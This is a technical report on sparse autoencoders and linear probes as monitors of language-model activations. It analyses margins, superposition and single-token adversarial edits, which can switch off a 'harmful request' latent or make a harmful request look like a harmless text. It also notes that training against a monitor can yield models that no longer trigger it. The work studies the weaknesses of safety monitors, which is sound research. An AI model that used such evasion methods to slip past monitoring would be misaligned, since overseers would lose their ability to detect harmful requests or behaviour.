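# The adversarial fragility of sparse-autoencoder features as monitoring signals

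## Reading a model's internal state with sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. People can often tell what the nonzero numbers represent. One number rises above zero on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, another on code with a bug in it, and another on talk of biological weapons. Researchers built SAEs mainly to find out how language models work, but a program could also watch the number for bioweapons or deception and raise an alarm whenever it rises above zero. Such an alarm is of little use if a small change of wording can switch it off. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal state using labelled examples, can serve the same purpose with less computation.

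### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. SAEs often take their activations from the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far. *Talking Heads*, a paper on how layers communicate in two language models, describes early layers writing features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers reading them out. Any information about a text that the model has computed and that later layers use should therefore be in the residual stream, which makes it a natural place to put a monitor.

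A model's internal state is hard to read from its neurons, the individual units inside a layer, because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

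Write h for an activation. The SAE has two halves. The encoder computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z has many more entries than h, and each entry is a latent. The encoder multiplies h by a latent's row of W_enc and adds a bias to get that latent's pre-activation. The function φ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and a latent is "active" if its resulting value is nonzero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds the results to get ĥ, which should be close to h.

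During training the language model stays fixed and the SAE adjusts its weights to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

small over a great many activations. The squared term is the error of the reconstruction, S(z) is a penalty on having many or large active latents, and λ sets how much one counts against the other. Neither term has anything to do with meaning. Nobody supplies a list of concepts; the hope is that concepts are what a short and accurate description of an activation will turn out to consist of.

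Even very large SAEs can lose a fair amount of the information in a model's activations, and a monitor that looks only at latents cannot detect what is lost. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstruction instead of the real activation, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

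There are three common choices of φ. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the k largest. JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold θ, which the SAE learns separately for each latent. Here is what they do to the same five pre-activations, with k = 2 and, to keep things simple, θ = 0.5 throughout:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
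| Pre-activation | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| ReLU | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Researchers moved away from ReLU because it lets through weak activations like latent 2's 0.3. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that a latent often has a small positive pre-activation even when its concept is absent. Lowering every bias by 0.5 would silence latent 2, but it would also cut latent 1 from 2.0 to 1.5 and make the reconstruction worse. A threshold can silence latent 2 without changing latent 1, because it affects only whether a latent is active and not how strongly. ReLU SAEs are also usually trained with a penalty on the total size of their latents, which pushes all values down, while the penalty for JumpReLU SAEs depends only on the number of active latents. TopK SAEs need no penalty because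 k already fixes that number.

Under TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents. If latent 5 rose from 0.6 to 1.2, latent 4 would drop to zero even though its own pre-activation had not changed. This is one of several ways a small shift can set a latent to zero.

All three functions discard negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this splits concepts with two poles, such as male and female, into separate latents or loses one pole. A linear probe can use movement either way along a direction as evidence.

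### Where the labels come from

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly (Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20), and look for what they have in common. Another language model often writes the description. A feature is a latent together with the concept people take it to represent.

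A latent's description is a guess from a small and unusual sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats it as a hypothesis about how the latent behaves. The description can be wrong because the latent is active on texts unrelated to the concept, which causes false alarms in a monitor, or because it stays at zero on texts that plainly contain the concept, which causes misses.

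Bricken and colleagues labelled one latent "Arabic script". They could check both whether it was active only on Arabic script and whether it was active on all of it, because the characters show which script a text is in. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 25% at the lowest activation values and 98% at the highest. The label is good by most standards, but in a random sample of text the latent was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different latent was active in exactly those places, so someone monitoring only the first latent would have missed them.

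A feature's top examples do not reveal where the feature is inactive despite matching its explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on an automated test because it covered every case in which the feature was active, but it also covered a great many in which the feature was inactive. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature at the smallest size became two at the middle size and eleven at the largest. Some concepts have no feature. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the model has no information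 about the concept, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating it as such.

Checking a latent against its label is even harder for the concepts a safety monitor would care about, because no list of characters can determine whether a text involves deception. Templeton and colleagues report that they had more trouble measuring misses than false alarms, partly because it is hard to generate texts about an abstract concept without bias. They did find features related to lying and power-seeking, but they caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A "deception" latent should be active when a model reads a novel about a con man, even though the model is not deceiving anyone. It is also not obvious beforehand which latent to watch. When the same researchers got Claude to claim falsely that it had forgotten a word, the active latent they picked out was labeled "internal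 conflicts and dilemmas".

The survey ranks the evidence for a latent's label by strength. A handful of activating examples is weak evidence. A description that predicts when the latent will be active on new texts, both with and without the concept, is better. Stronger evidence comes from near misses and counterexamples, and from showing that the description does not fit neighbouring latents equally well. The survey also includes adversarial inputs among the tests of a description's limits. An attack that turns off a "bioweapons" latent on a text about bioweapons is also a counterexample to the label.

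### Three monitors

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, such as a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, and doesn't need an SAE. Training finds a constant c and a vector w, with one weight for each entry of the activation h, so that the score σ(w·h + c) is near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

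An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier trained on z instead of h, so it needs a trained SAE as well as the labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built their probes by averaging each latent over each class, keeping the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most, and fitting a logistic regression to those. The latents don't need names, but names let a person see what the probe relies on. In a preliminary note, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that a bioweapons classifier relied on a latent that was active on instructions about academic formatting. In their synthetic training data, requests for a given word count or italic headers happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts.

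A single-feature alarm needs no labelled examples. Someone picks a latent by its description and flags any text on which it is active. The idea is about as old as the current wave of SAE research. *Towards Monosemanticity* already listed monitoring for a specific feature among the things a good decomposition would allow. The alarm depends on the description being right, because it uses only one latent, chosen by what its top-activating texts suggested. A probe can combine many latents and learn from examples which of them are reliable.

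All three also need a pooling rule to turn many tokens into one verdict per text. The rule can use only the last token, as Kantamneni and colleagues mostly did, or take each latent's maximum over the whole text. Taking the maximum catches a concept that appears early and then disappears. But it also gives an SAE probe roughly a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, by the estimate in the bioweapons note, and therefore more chance correlations to fit.

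Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesized that a probe on SAE latents would overfit less than an ordinary linear probe, but their experiments mostly went against this. The argument for the hypothesis is that a linear probe has thousands of free weights, so when examples are few or noisy, many settings of those weights fit the training set without capturing the intended concept. If latents correspond to concepts, and the SAE found those concepts without seeing the labels, then a probe restricted to 16 latents has far fewer ways to fit the training set by accident and should hold up better on new data. The academic-formatting latent points to one weakness in this argument. Even if every latent corresponds to a real concept, a probe that chooses latents by their fit to the training labels can still choose one, such as academic formatting, that has nothing to do with harm.

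### How monitors fail, and how to count the failures

An attacker may reword a harmful request, or add text to it, to lower the monitor's score without changing the substance of the request. The hardest version to withstand is an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises against the monitor in use.

A monitor can also fail without an attacker when its inputs differ in kind from its training data, which is called distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for this by, for example, translating prompts into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

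The model itself may also change. If a developer rewards a model during training for not triggering a monitor, or repeatedly discards versions that trigger it, the model may behave as before while its activations no longer trigger the monitor, even on ordinary inputs.

This report is mainly about adversarial fragility, which concerns altered inputs. Most of the experiments comparing SAE probes with linear probes tested unfamiliar data instead, so the comparison has to rely on them. They are imperfect evidence about attacks, because an attacker searches for the worst case and unfamiliar data aren't selected that way. A monitor that works well on a new language might still fail when an attacker chooses a few words carefully. If a monitor already fails on a new language, a weak attack would probably be enough to defeat it.

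One measure that recurs in these experiments is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor flags every request that scores above 0.5, and four harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It misses one of the four, so its false negative rate is 25%.

The AUROC (some papers write AUC) is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the cutoff. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect monitor gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.5.

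A monitor's AUROC can stay the same while its false negative rate at a fixed cutoff rises sharply. For example, on some new kind of text, every score might be half its former value, for harmful and harmless text alike. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but the highest score is now 0.45. With the cutoff left at 0.5, the monitor flags nothing and its false negative rate is 100%.

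An alarm based on a single latent can miss many harmful requests even if it never raises a false alarm, because a latent is exactly zero on most texts. If the latent is active on one of the four harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, the alarm misses 75% of the harmful requests and has an AUROC of 0.625, with ties counted as half.

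## Why a small shift can switch a sparse feature on or off

Every monitor in the previous section makes a comparison. A probe compares a score with a cutoff, and an SAE compares a latent's pre-activation with a threshold or with the pre-activations of other latents. Each comparison defines a boundary in activation space. A change of wording shifts the activation from h to h + δ, and the monitor's reading changes only if that shift crosses the boundary. The distance from h to the boundary, called the margin, is therefore the length of the smallest shift that can change the reading.

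### The smallest shift for each monitor

A linear probe gives h the score s = w·h + c and flags it if s is above a cutoff t. A shift δ changes s by w·δ. Among all shifts of a given length, the one that points along w changes the score most, by ‖w‖ times that length. A shift at right angles to w leaves the score alone, however long it is. So the smallest shift that changes the probe's verdict has length

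|s − t| / ‖w‖.

The same argument works for a JumpReLU latent. Let e_i be latent i's row of W_enc, b_i its bias and a_i = e_i·h + b_i its pre-activation. The latent switches on or off when a_i crosses its threshold θ_i, which takes a shift of length

|a_i − θ_i| / ‖e_i‖.

A ReLU latent is the case θ_i = 0, so an alarm on a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a linear probe with weights e_i and cutoff θ_i. An ordinary probe gets its weights by fitting labelled requests, and its training loss keeps falling as the harmful requests move further above the cutoff. SAE training instead chooses e_i and θ_i to reconstruct activations from a few latents. That objective does not reward keeping texts about bioweapons far above the cutoff.

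Under TopK there is no fixed threshold. The set of active latents changes as soon as some inactive latent j overtakes some active latent i. A shift δ changes the gap a_i − a_j by (e_i − e_j)·δ, so the smallest shift that changes the set is the minimum, over every active i and every inactive j, of

(a_i − a_j) / ‖e_i − e_j‖.

For a particular active latent i, the same minimum with i held fixed is only a lower bound on the shift needed to switch i off, because when an inactive latent j overtakes i, a weaker active latent may drop out instead.

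The numbers in this table are made up for illustration. All the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so ‖e_i − e_j‖ is √2.

| Reading | Current value | Boundary | Smallest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Weak JumpReLU latent | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Strong JumpReLU latent | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Weakest active latent under TopK | 0.82 | 0.80 (strongest inactive latent) | about 0.014 |

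The strong latent withstands a shift twice as large as the probe does, and the weak latent withstands a much smaller one. So sparsity alone does not make a reading fragile. Fragility depends on the margin, which varies from text to text for the same latent. Margins can be compared only after dividing each by the length of its weight vector. If the strong latent had the same margin but a weight vector of length 10 instead of 1, a shift of 0.4 would switch it off.

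The set of active latents changes as soon as any one latent switches on or off. An SAE typically has dozens or hundreds of active latents and thousands or millions of inactive ones, so some are nearly always close to switching. The set can therefore change long before its most strongly active latents switch off. A monitor that compares which latents are active on two texts will detect these changes, but an alarm on one strongly active latent will not.

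An SAE probe behaves like an ordinary linear probe until the set of active latents changes. Suppose it gives latent i the weight v_i. While the active set stays the same, its score is a linear function of h with weight vector Σ v_i e_i, summed over the active latents, so the formula for a linear probe applies. When a JumpReLU latent crosses its threshold, its value jumps between θ_i and zero, and the score jumps by v_i θ_i. When two latents swap places under TopK at a common value a, the score jumps by (v_j − v_i)a. A ReLU latent reaches zero gradually, so the score doesn't jump. Marginal latents can therefore switch constantly with little effect on an SAE probe that gives them little weight, but a small shift can change the score sharply if the probe relies on a latent that is only just active.

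### How thin the margins are in a trained SAE

The TopK gap of 0.02 in the table is much larger than the typical gap in one trained SAE. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap between the weakest active latent and the strongest inactive one in a TopK SAE. The median was 0.0001, and 99% of gaps were no larger than 0.0006. The SAE had 2,048 latents, 256 of them active on each token, and was trained on the activations of a one-layer language model.

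Baker and Li studied a variant of the SAE that adds random noise to every pre-activation before selecting the active latents. The noise was meant to push the SAE towards broader and sturdier features. To measure how much the noise changed the selection, they ran the same token through the encoder twice and computed the Jaccard overlap of the two active sets, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical. Two random sets of 256 latents would have an overlap of 0.067.

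| Initial noise level | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.263 |
| 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.553 |
| 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.719 |
| 0.050 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.709 |

BatchTopK (the middle column) keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of the k largest on each token. At the lowest noise level, the TopK overlap of 0.292 means the two runs shared roughly 116 of their 256 latents. At the highest noise level, they shared about 36, compared with 32 expected by chance. The JumpReLU overlap of 0.709 corresponds to about 224 shared latents out of 270.

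JumpReLU's advantage fits the geometry, since each latent has its own threshold and isn't switched off because another latent rises. But in JumpReLU SAEs, the two highest noise levels cut the number of active latents to 122 and 203, against a target of 256, because noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. For a monitor, that would mean a widespread loss of active latents.

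These figures are poor estimates of how an SAE would behave under attack. Baker and Li added noise to each latent separately, whereas a change of wording shifts the model's activation and so moves all the pre-activations together. Even their lowest noise level was at least 80 times the typical gap, so it was almost certain to scramble the selection. At the 0.223 level, the latents that changed between runs included some from the top of the ranking, so strong latents stay active more reliably than weak ones only while the noise is small compared with their margins. This SAE also activated one latent in eight, a far larger share than in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The gap itself is a more transferable result, since Baker and Li measured it in an ordinary SAE without noise, and it leaves TopK with almost no protection against small shifts at the edge of the active set.

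### Which shifts a change of words can produce

An attacker edits text and doesn't control δ directly. Replacing a given token can produce at most one shift for each other token in the model's vocabulary, and possibly none of these shifts points along e_i. The margin therefore guarantees only that a shift shorter than it can't change the reading. Whether a longer shift changes the reading depends on how much of that shift lies along the relevant weight vector.

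If an activation has 4,096 entries, a shift in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given e_i. A random shift would therefore need a length of about 19 to move the weak latent in the table by 0.3. A random shift could still easily change which latents are active, because it only has to move one of many marginal latents. Switching off one chosen latent requires either a shift aimed at it or luck.

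The model represents concepts as directions in its activations, so changing a word that bears on a concept should shift the activation along that concept's direction rather than a random one. Because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it, a single edit near the start of a text can shift the activations of every later token. Experiments that swap one token at a time measure how large these effects are.

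*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared six ways of altering a prompt and found that adding irrelevant or distracting context, or wrapping the prompt in a new format, changed the set of active latents more than small local edits such as stray punctuation or a substituted word. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that how much the meaning changed for people did not match how much the active set changed. An attacker might therefore be able to alter the latents by changing the text around a harmful request while leaving the request intact.

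The pooling rule also affects how hard an attack is. If an alarm uses a latent's maximum over all tokens, an attacker can cause a false alarm by pushing the latent above the threshold on a single token, but to avoid detection they must keep it below the threshold on every token.

### Superposition and interference

An attacker can also shift a latent through unrelated concepts. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions, as the previous section described, is called superposition. It causes interference because the concepts' directions are not quite at right angles, so the presence of one concept looks like a small amount of several others.

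*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed superposition arising in very small networks. The researchers trained a network to compress five features, which here are just its input numbers, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

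The pentagon is a good place to see interference at work. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions v_i, each of length 1 and multiplied by the concept's strength x_i. Reading concept j by projecting the activation onto v_j gives

v_j·h = x_j + Σ x_i (v_j·v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. If one neighbour of an absent concept has strength 1, the concept reads 0.31 when it should read 0. The network can hide this by subtracting 0.4 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours are present, the reading is 0.62, which becomes 0.22 after the subtraction, and the absent concept now appears to be there. In ordinary data this would be rare, because concepts that are seldom present are very seldom present together. An attacker can combine them on purpose.

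With many dimensions, each contribution can be tiny and the total still large. If 400 other concepts each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising them all by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 1.0, with each concept contributing only 0.0025.

Interference can also hide a concept. Suppose two concepts are stored in opposite directions along one line, so the activation is x₁ − x₂. If only one is present at a time, a ReLU on each side reads both correctly. If both are present with equal strength, the activation is zero and so are both readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares linear and ReLU readers in this two-concept case. As the concepts become rarer, a ReLU reader recovers almost all of the variation in each, whereas any linear reader misses at least half. An SAE's nonlinearity therefore gives it an advantage over a purely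 linear reading on ordinary text, but that advantage depends on concepts appearing in their usual sparse combinations.

Linear probes are also affected. A probe's score w·h changes with every concept whose direction overlaps with w, by the same formula. Training a probe on labelled examples can avoid overlaps that would cause errors on those examples, but it doesn't protect against combinations of concepts missing from the training data.

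### Does superposition make networks vulnerable?

Elhage and colleagues offered what they called preliminary evidence that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. For each feature in their toy networks, they calculated the input change that would distort it most, and they used the worst of these changes as the attack. Two later papers report further tests of the link, and a third reports results that complicate it.

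In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied how often features were present to vary the amount of superposition, then attacked each network by changing its inputs by a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. The dip suggests that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as their total amount.

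Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition. The average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence of a causal link between superposition and robustness in toy networks.

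The evidence from a realistic network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis fitted SAEs to versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They found that the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct at the same sparsity. They read this as a sign of less superposition, since an SAE has more to rebuild when more features share the space. But reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and they could not change the superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

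*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. The paper calculates an effective number of features from how an SAE's total activation is divided among its latents. If superposition were the main cause, robust training should always lower this number. Instead, robust training raised it on two-class image tasks, in some cases doubling it, and lowered it by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Networks with spare capacity seem able to become robust by adding features, so a high feature count doesn't by itself show that a network is easy to attack.

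*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of the mechanism. Its toy network receives numbers that count as evidence for different classes, compresses them through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and has to name the class with the most evidence. Adding up the evidence gives the correct answer, so the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing that answer.

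If a network scores classes j and k with vectors w_j and w_k, the best attack shifts the activation along w_k − w_j, just as the best attack on two latents competing under TopK shifts it along e_i − e_j. When the class vectors overlap instead of being orthogonal, evidence for unrelated classes also affects which of the two classes scores higher, and the attacker can use all of it.

Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best input change from the network's weights and compared it with the changes that a standard attack algorithm found. Across five training runs per setting, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random changes had a similarity of about zero. Attacks made on one network also worked on others that had arranged their features similarly, and the success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the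 arrangements became more alike. If the same were true of monitored language models, an attacker could prepare an attack on a similar model without access to the monitored one. Attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the output had the structure that the theory predicts.

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A network without it could still be vulnerable, for example because it relies on patterns in its training data that are predictive but easy to disturb. These robustness experiments all used toy networks or image classifiers. An attacker can adjust every input number to these models by a small amount, but can't do that with text. The experiments make interference a plausible route for attacks on a language model's latents, but nobody in this line of work tried such an attack.

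### When sparsity protects

An older line of theory reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that sparse codes can make a classifier provably harder to fool. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied a linear classifier that reads a sparse code z of an input x. Their encoder finds the code afresh for each input by minimising

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

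where the columns of D are the available directions, or atoms, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code. An inactive atom enters the code only when its match with the unexplained part of the input reaches λ. The encoder gap τ_s says how far the atoms are from doing so, leaving out the s closest ones.

From this gap they derived a certificate, meaning a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. The answer is safe against any change no longer than the smaller of

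τ_s / 2 and ρ√(1 − η_s) / C.

Here ρ is the margin by which the winning class leads, C is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, and η_s measures how far groups of s atoms are from being at right angles. Raising λ makes the code sparser and can widen the gap, but the certified distance can never exceed λ/2. A larger λ also limits what the code can represent, which eventually reduces accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 allowed larger certified distances but made the codes simpler.

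Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the idea to ordinary ReLU networks. An inactive ReLU unit stays inactive under any shift shorter than |w·h + b| / ‖w‖, the margin given at the start of this section. Within that distance the unit contributes nothing, so one can delete it and analyze a smaller network that is less sensitive to input changes. Assuming that more units stay inactive lowers the remaining network's sensitivity further, but shortens the distance over which the analysis holds, because some of those units are closer to switching on. The certificate uses the best compromise between the two. They report that this reduced their bound on a network's sensitivity by a factor of two to three in typical settings.

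This theory is compatible with the thin margins in Baker and Li's SAE because it certifies the classifier's answer while allowing the active set to change. When s is larger than the number of active atoms, the gap leaves out the marginal atoms, and only the remaining ones must stay inactive. The theory is also consistent with the superposition papers on overlap, since a larger η_s shrinks the second term of the certificate. Sparsity helps because it prevents an attacker from using most directions, and overlap reduces that benefit.

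The certificates don't apply directly to current SAEs. In both papers, a newly active latent has a value close to zero, so it barely affects the classifier's output. A JumpReLU latent jumps from zero to its threshold value when it activates, and under TopK one latent can replace another of equal size. These jumps could change an SAE probe's classification even if the shift that caused them was tiny. Some researchers now train SAEs with limits on their sensitivity, which addresses part of the problem. The theory is also of little use for a single-feature alarm, which fails as soon as its latent switches off, whereas an SAE probe can lose one marginal latent and still have others that support the same classification.

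## Experiments that change one token and watch the features

To test directly whether a small edit switches the latents of a language model's SAE, one can edit a text and compare the latents before and after. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, using single-token edits chosen by computer search. The paper first appeared in May 2025 under a different title, and they published a revised version at EACL in March 2026. In the published abstract, they conclude that SAE features are fragile and might be ill-suited to monitoring unless someone finds a way to denoise them.

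The evidence for fragility is good, but whether it makes SAEs unfit for monitoring depends on what the monitor reads. In one control, substituting ordinary synonyms badly disturbed the set of active latents as a whole but didn't switch off any of the selected strong latents.

### How Li and colleagues define robustness

The definition starts from an ideal in which every text has a true list of the concepts in it, with a strength for each, and a perfect SAE gives two texts similar latents exactly when their lists are similar. A real SAE can give very different latents to two texts that mean nearly the same thing, so that a reworded threat no longer looks like a threat. It can also give nearly the same latents to two texts on unrelated subjects, so that a threat looks like a question about wristwatches.

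Nobody has the true lists, so the researchers count edits instead. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Li and colleagues assume that it tracks the difference in meaning to within constant factors:

L₁ · d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x, x′)

Here d_x is the edit distance, d_c is the difference in meaning, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants.

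Taken literally, this can't be right for all texts. Replacing "safe" with "lethal" in a sentence about a drug is one edit and reverses the meaning, so L₂ has to be large. Rewriting the same sentence from scratch may take a dozen edits and preserve the meaning, so L₁ has to be close to zero. With such constants, the inequality rules out very little. But the experiments require only that their edits mostly preserved the meaning of the texts they changed, which one can check on the edited texts.

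The robustness of an SAE on a text x then depends on how far the latents can move within a fixed number of edits:

max d_z(z, z′), over all x′ with d_x(x, x′) ≤ ε

The vectors z and z′ are the latents for x and x′. A larger value of this maximum means a less robust SAE. In the published experiments, ε is one token.

The distance d_z has two forms, one for the whole set of latents and one for a single latent. For the whole set, it is 1 minus the concept overlap ratio, which is the share of the k most active latents that two texts have in common. Suppose k is 5 and the most active latents are 3, 8, 15, 21 and 40 on the original text, and 8, 15, 22, 40 and 57 after the edit. Latents 8, 15 and 40 are on both lists, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, and the distance is 0.4. The Jaccard overlap that Baker and Li used would be 3/7, or 0.43, for the same lists, so the figures from the two studies are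 not directly comparable.

For a single latent, d_z is 1 if the latent has switched between active and inactive, and 0 if it hasn't.

An attack can be untargeted, which means that it tries to move the latents away from where they were, or targeted, which means that it tries to make them match those of a second, unrelated text. With the choice between the whole set and a single latent, and between switching a latent on and switching it off, this gives six tasks:

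| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | Lower the overlap with the original text | Raise the overlap with the unrelated text |
| Switch one latent on | A latent with one of the lowest values on the original text | A latent that is strongly active on the unrelated text and inactive on the original |
| Switch one latent off | One of the most active latents on the original text | A latent that is strongly active on the original text and inactive on the unrelated one |

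The task at the bottom right most closely resembles evading a single-feature alarm. If the original text is a harmful request and the unrelated text is harmless, the attack has to turn off a latent that distinguished the two.

### Models, texts and search

Li and colleagues attacked SAEs for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. The Gemma SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the smaller model and 16,000 or 131,000 for the larger. The Llama SAE was a TopK SAE with 131,000 latents.

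The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and came from four datasets. The researchers paired harmful instructions from AdvBench with harmless prompts. AG News supplied business headlines paired with sports headlines, and SST2 supplied positive and negative phrases from film reviews. The researchers generated the fourth dataset, which pairs sentences about art and the humanities with sentences about science and technology. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, they picked 200 pairs whose latents initially overlapped by less than 30%, or less than 35% for Gemma 2 2B.

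After each text they added a short prompt, the opening of a sentence that says what the previous sentence is about, and read the latents only at the prompt's last token. The prompt was meant to collect the meaning of the text at that token. Otherwise the activation at the last token might mostly reflect the model's prediction of the next word.

To find an edit, a program used the model's gradients to shortlist tokens likely to move the latents in the desired direction, then tried some of them and kept the best. The attack is therefore adaptive and requires full access to the model and the SAE. The program ran once for every position in the text and once more to add a token at the end, and the published figures are averages over all these runs. An attacker who could pick the best position would do at least as well as the average. Li and colleagues ran everything on one GPU and expect more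 computation to make the attacks stronger.

The first version of the paper treated replacing a token and adding tokens at the end as separate attacks, and in one setting it allowed three added tokens. It used a second language model to judge whether the attacked model still summarised the text in the same way. The published version limits every attack to one token and checks the meaning with linear probes and the researchers' own reading of the summaries.

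### What one searched token did

The main results are for the 131,000-latent SAE at layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, on AdvBench. Changing one token nearly doubled the overlap between a harmful request and an unrelated harmless text. In the untargeted attack, changing one token cut the request's overlap with its original version to roughly 20–30%, about as low as the overlap between the unrelated pairs before any change, which was under 30%.

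Two random sets of a hundred latents out of 131,000 would share almost none. Unrelated texts share a sizeable part of their latents, probably because every text ended in the same added prompt, which would activate some of the same latents whatever came before it.

Part of the doubling may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. They kept only pairs with low overlap, and almost any change tends to raise an unusually low value. Swapping in random unrelated words would show how much of the increase depends on the search.

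The attack on single latents succeeded for over 60% of those selected, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. These rates are averages over positions, so a 90% rate means that an edit almost anywhere in the text could switch the latent off.

Changing one token also worked on latents that weren't already close to switching. The paper prints eight examples of deactivation, in which latents that ranked between 3rd and 16th in the whole SAE fell to ranks between 1,247th and 53,728th. In four examples of activation, latents that ranked below 8,000th rose to 22nd or higher. The researchers selected these examples from successful cases, so they don't show how far latents typically move, but they do show that a single token can affect more than the weakest active latents.

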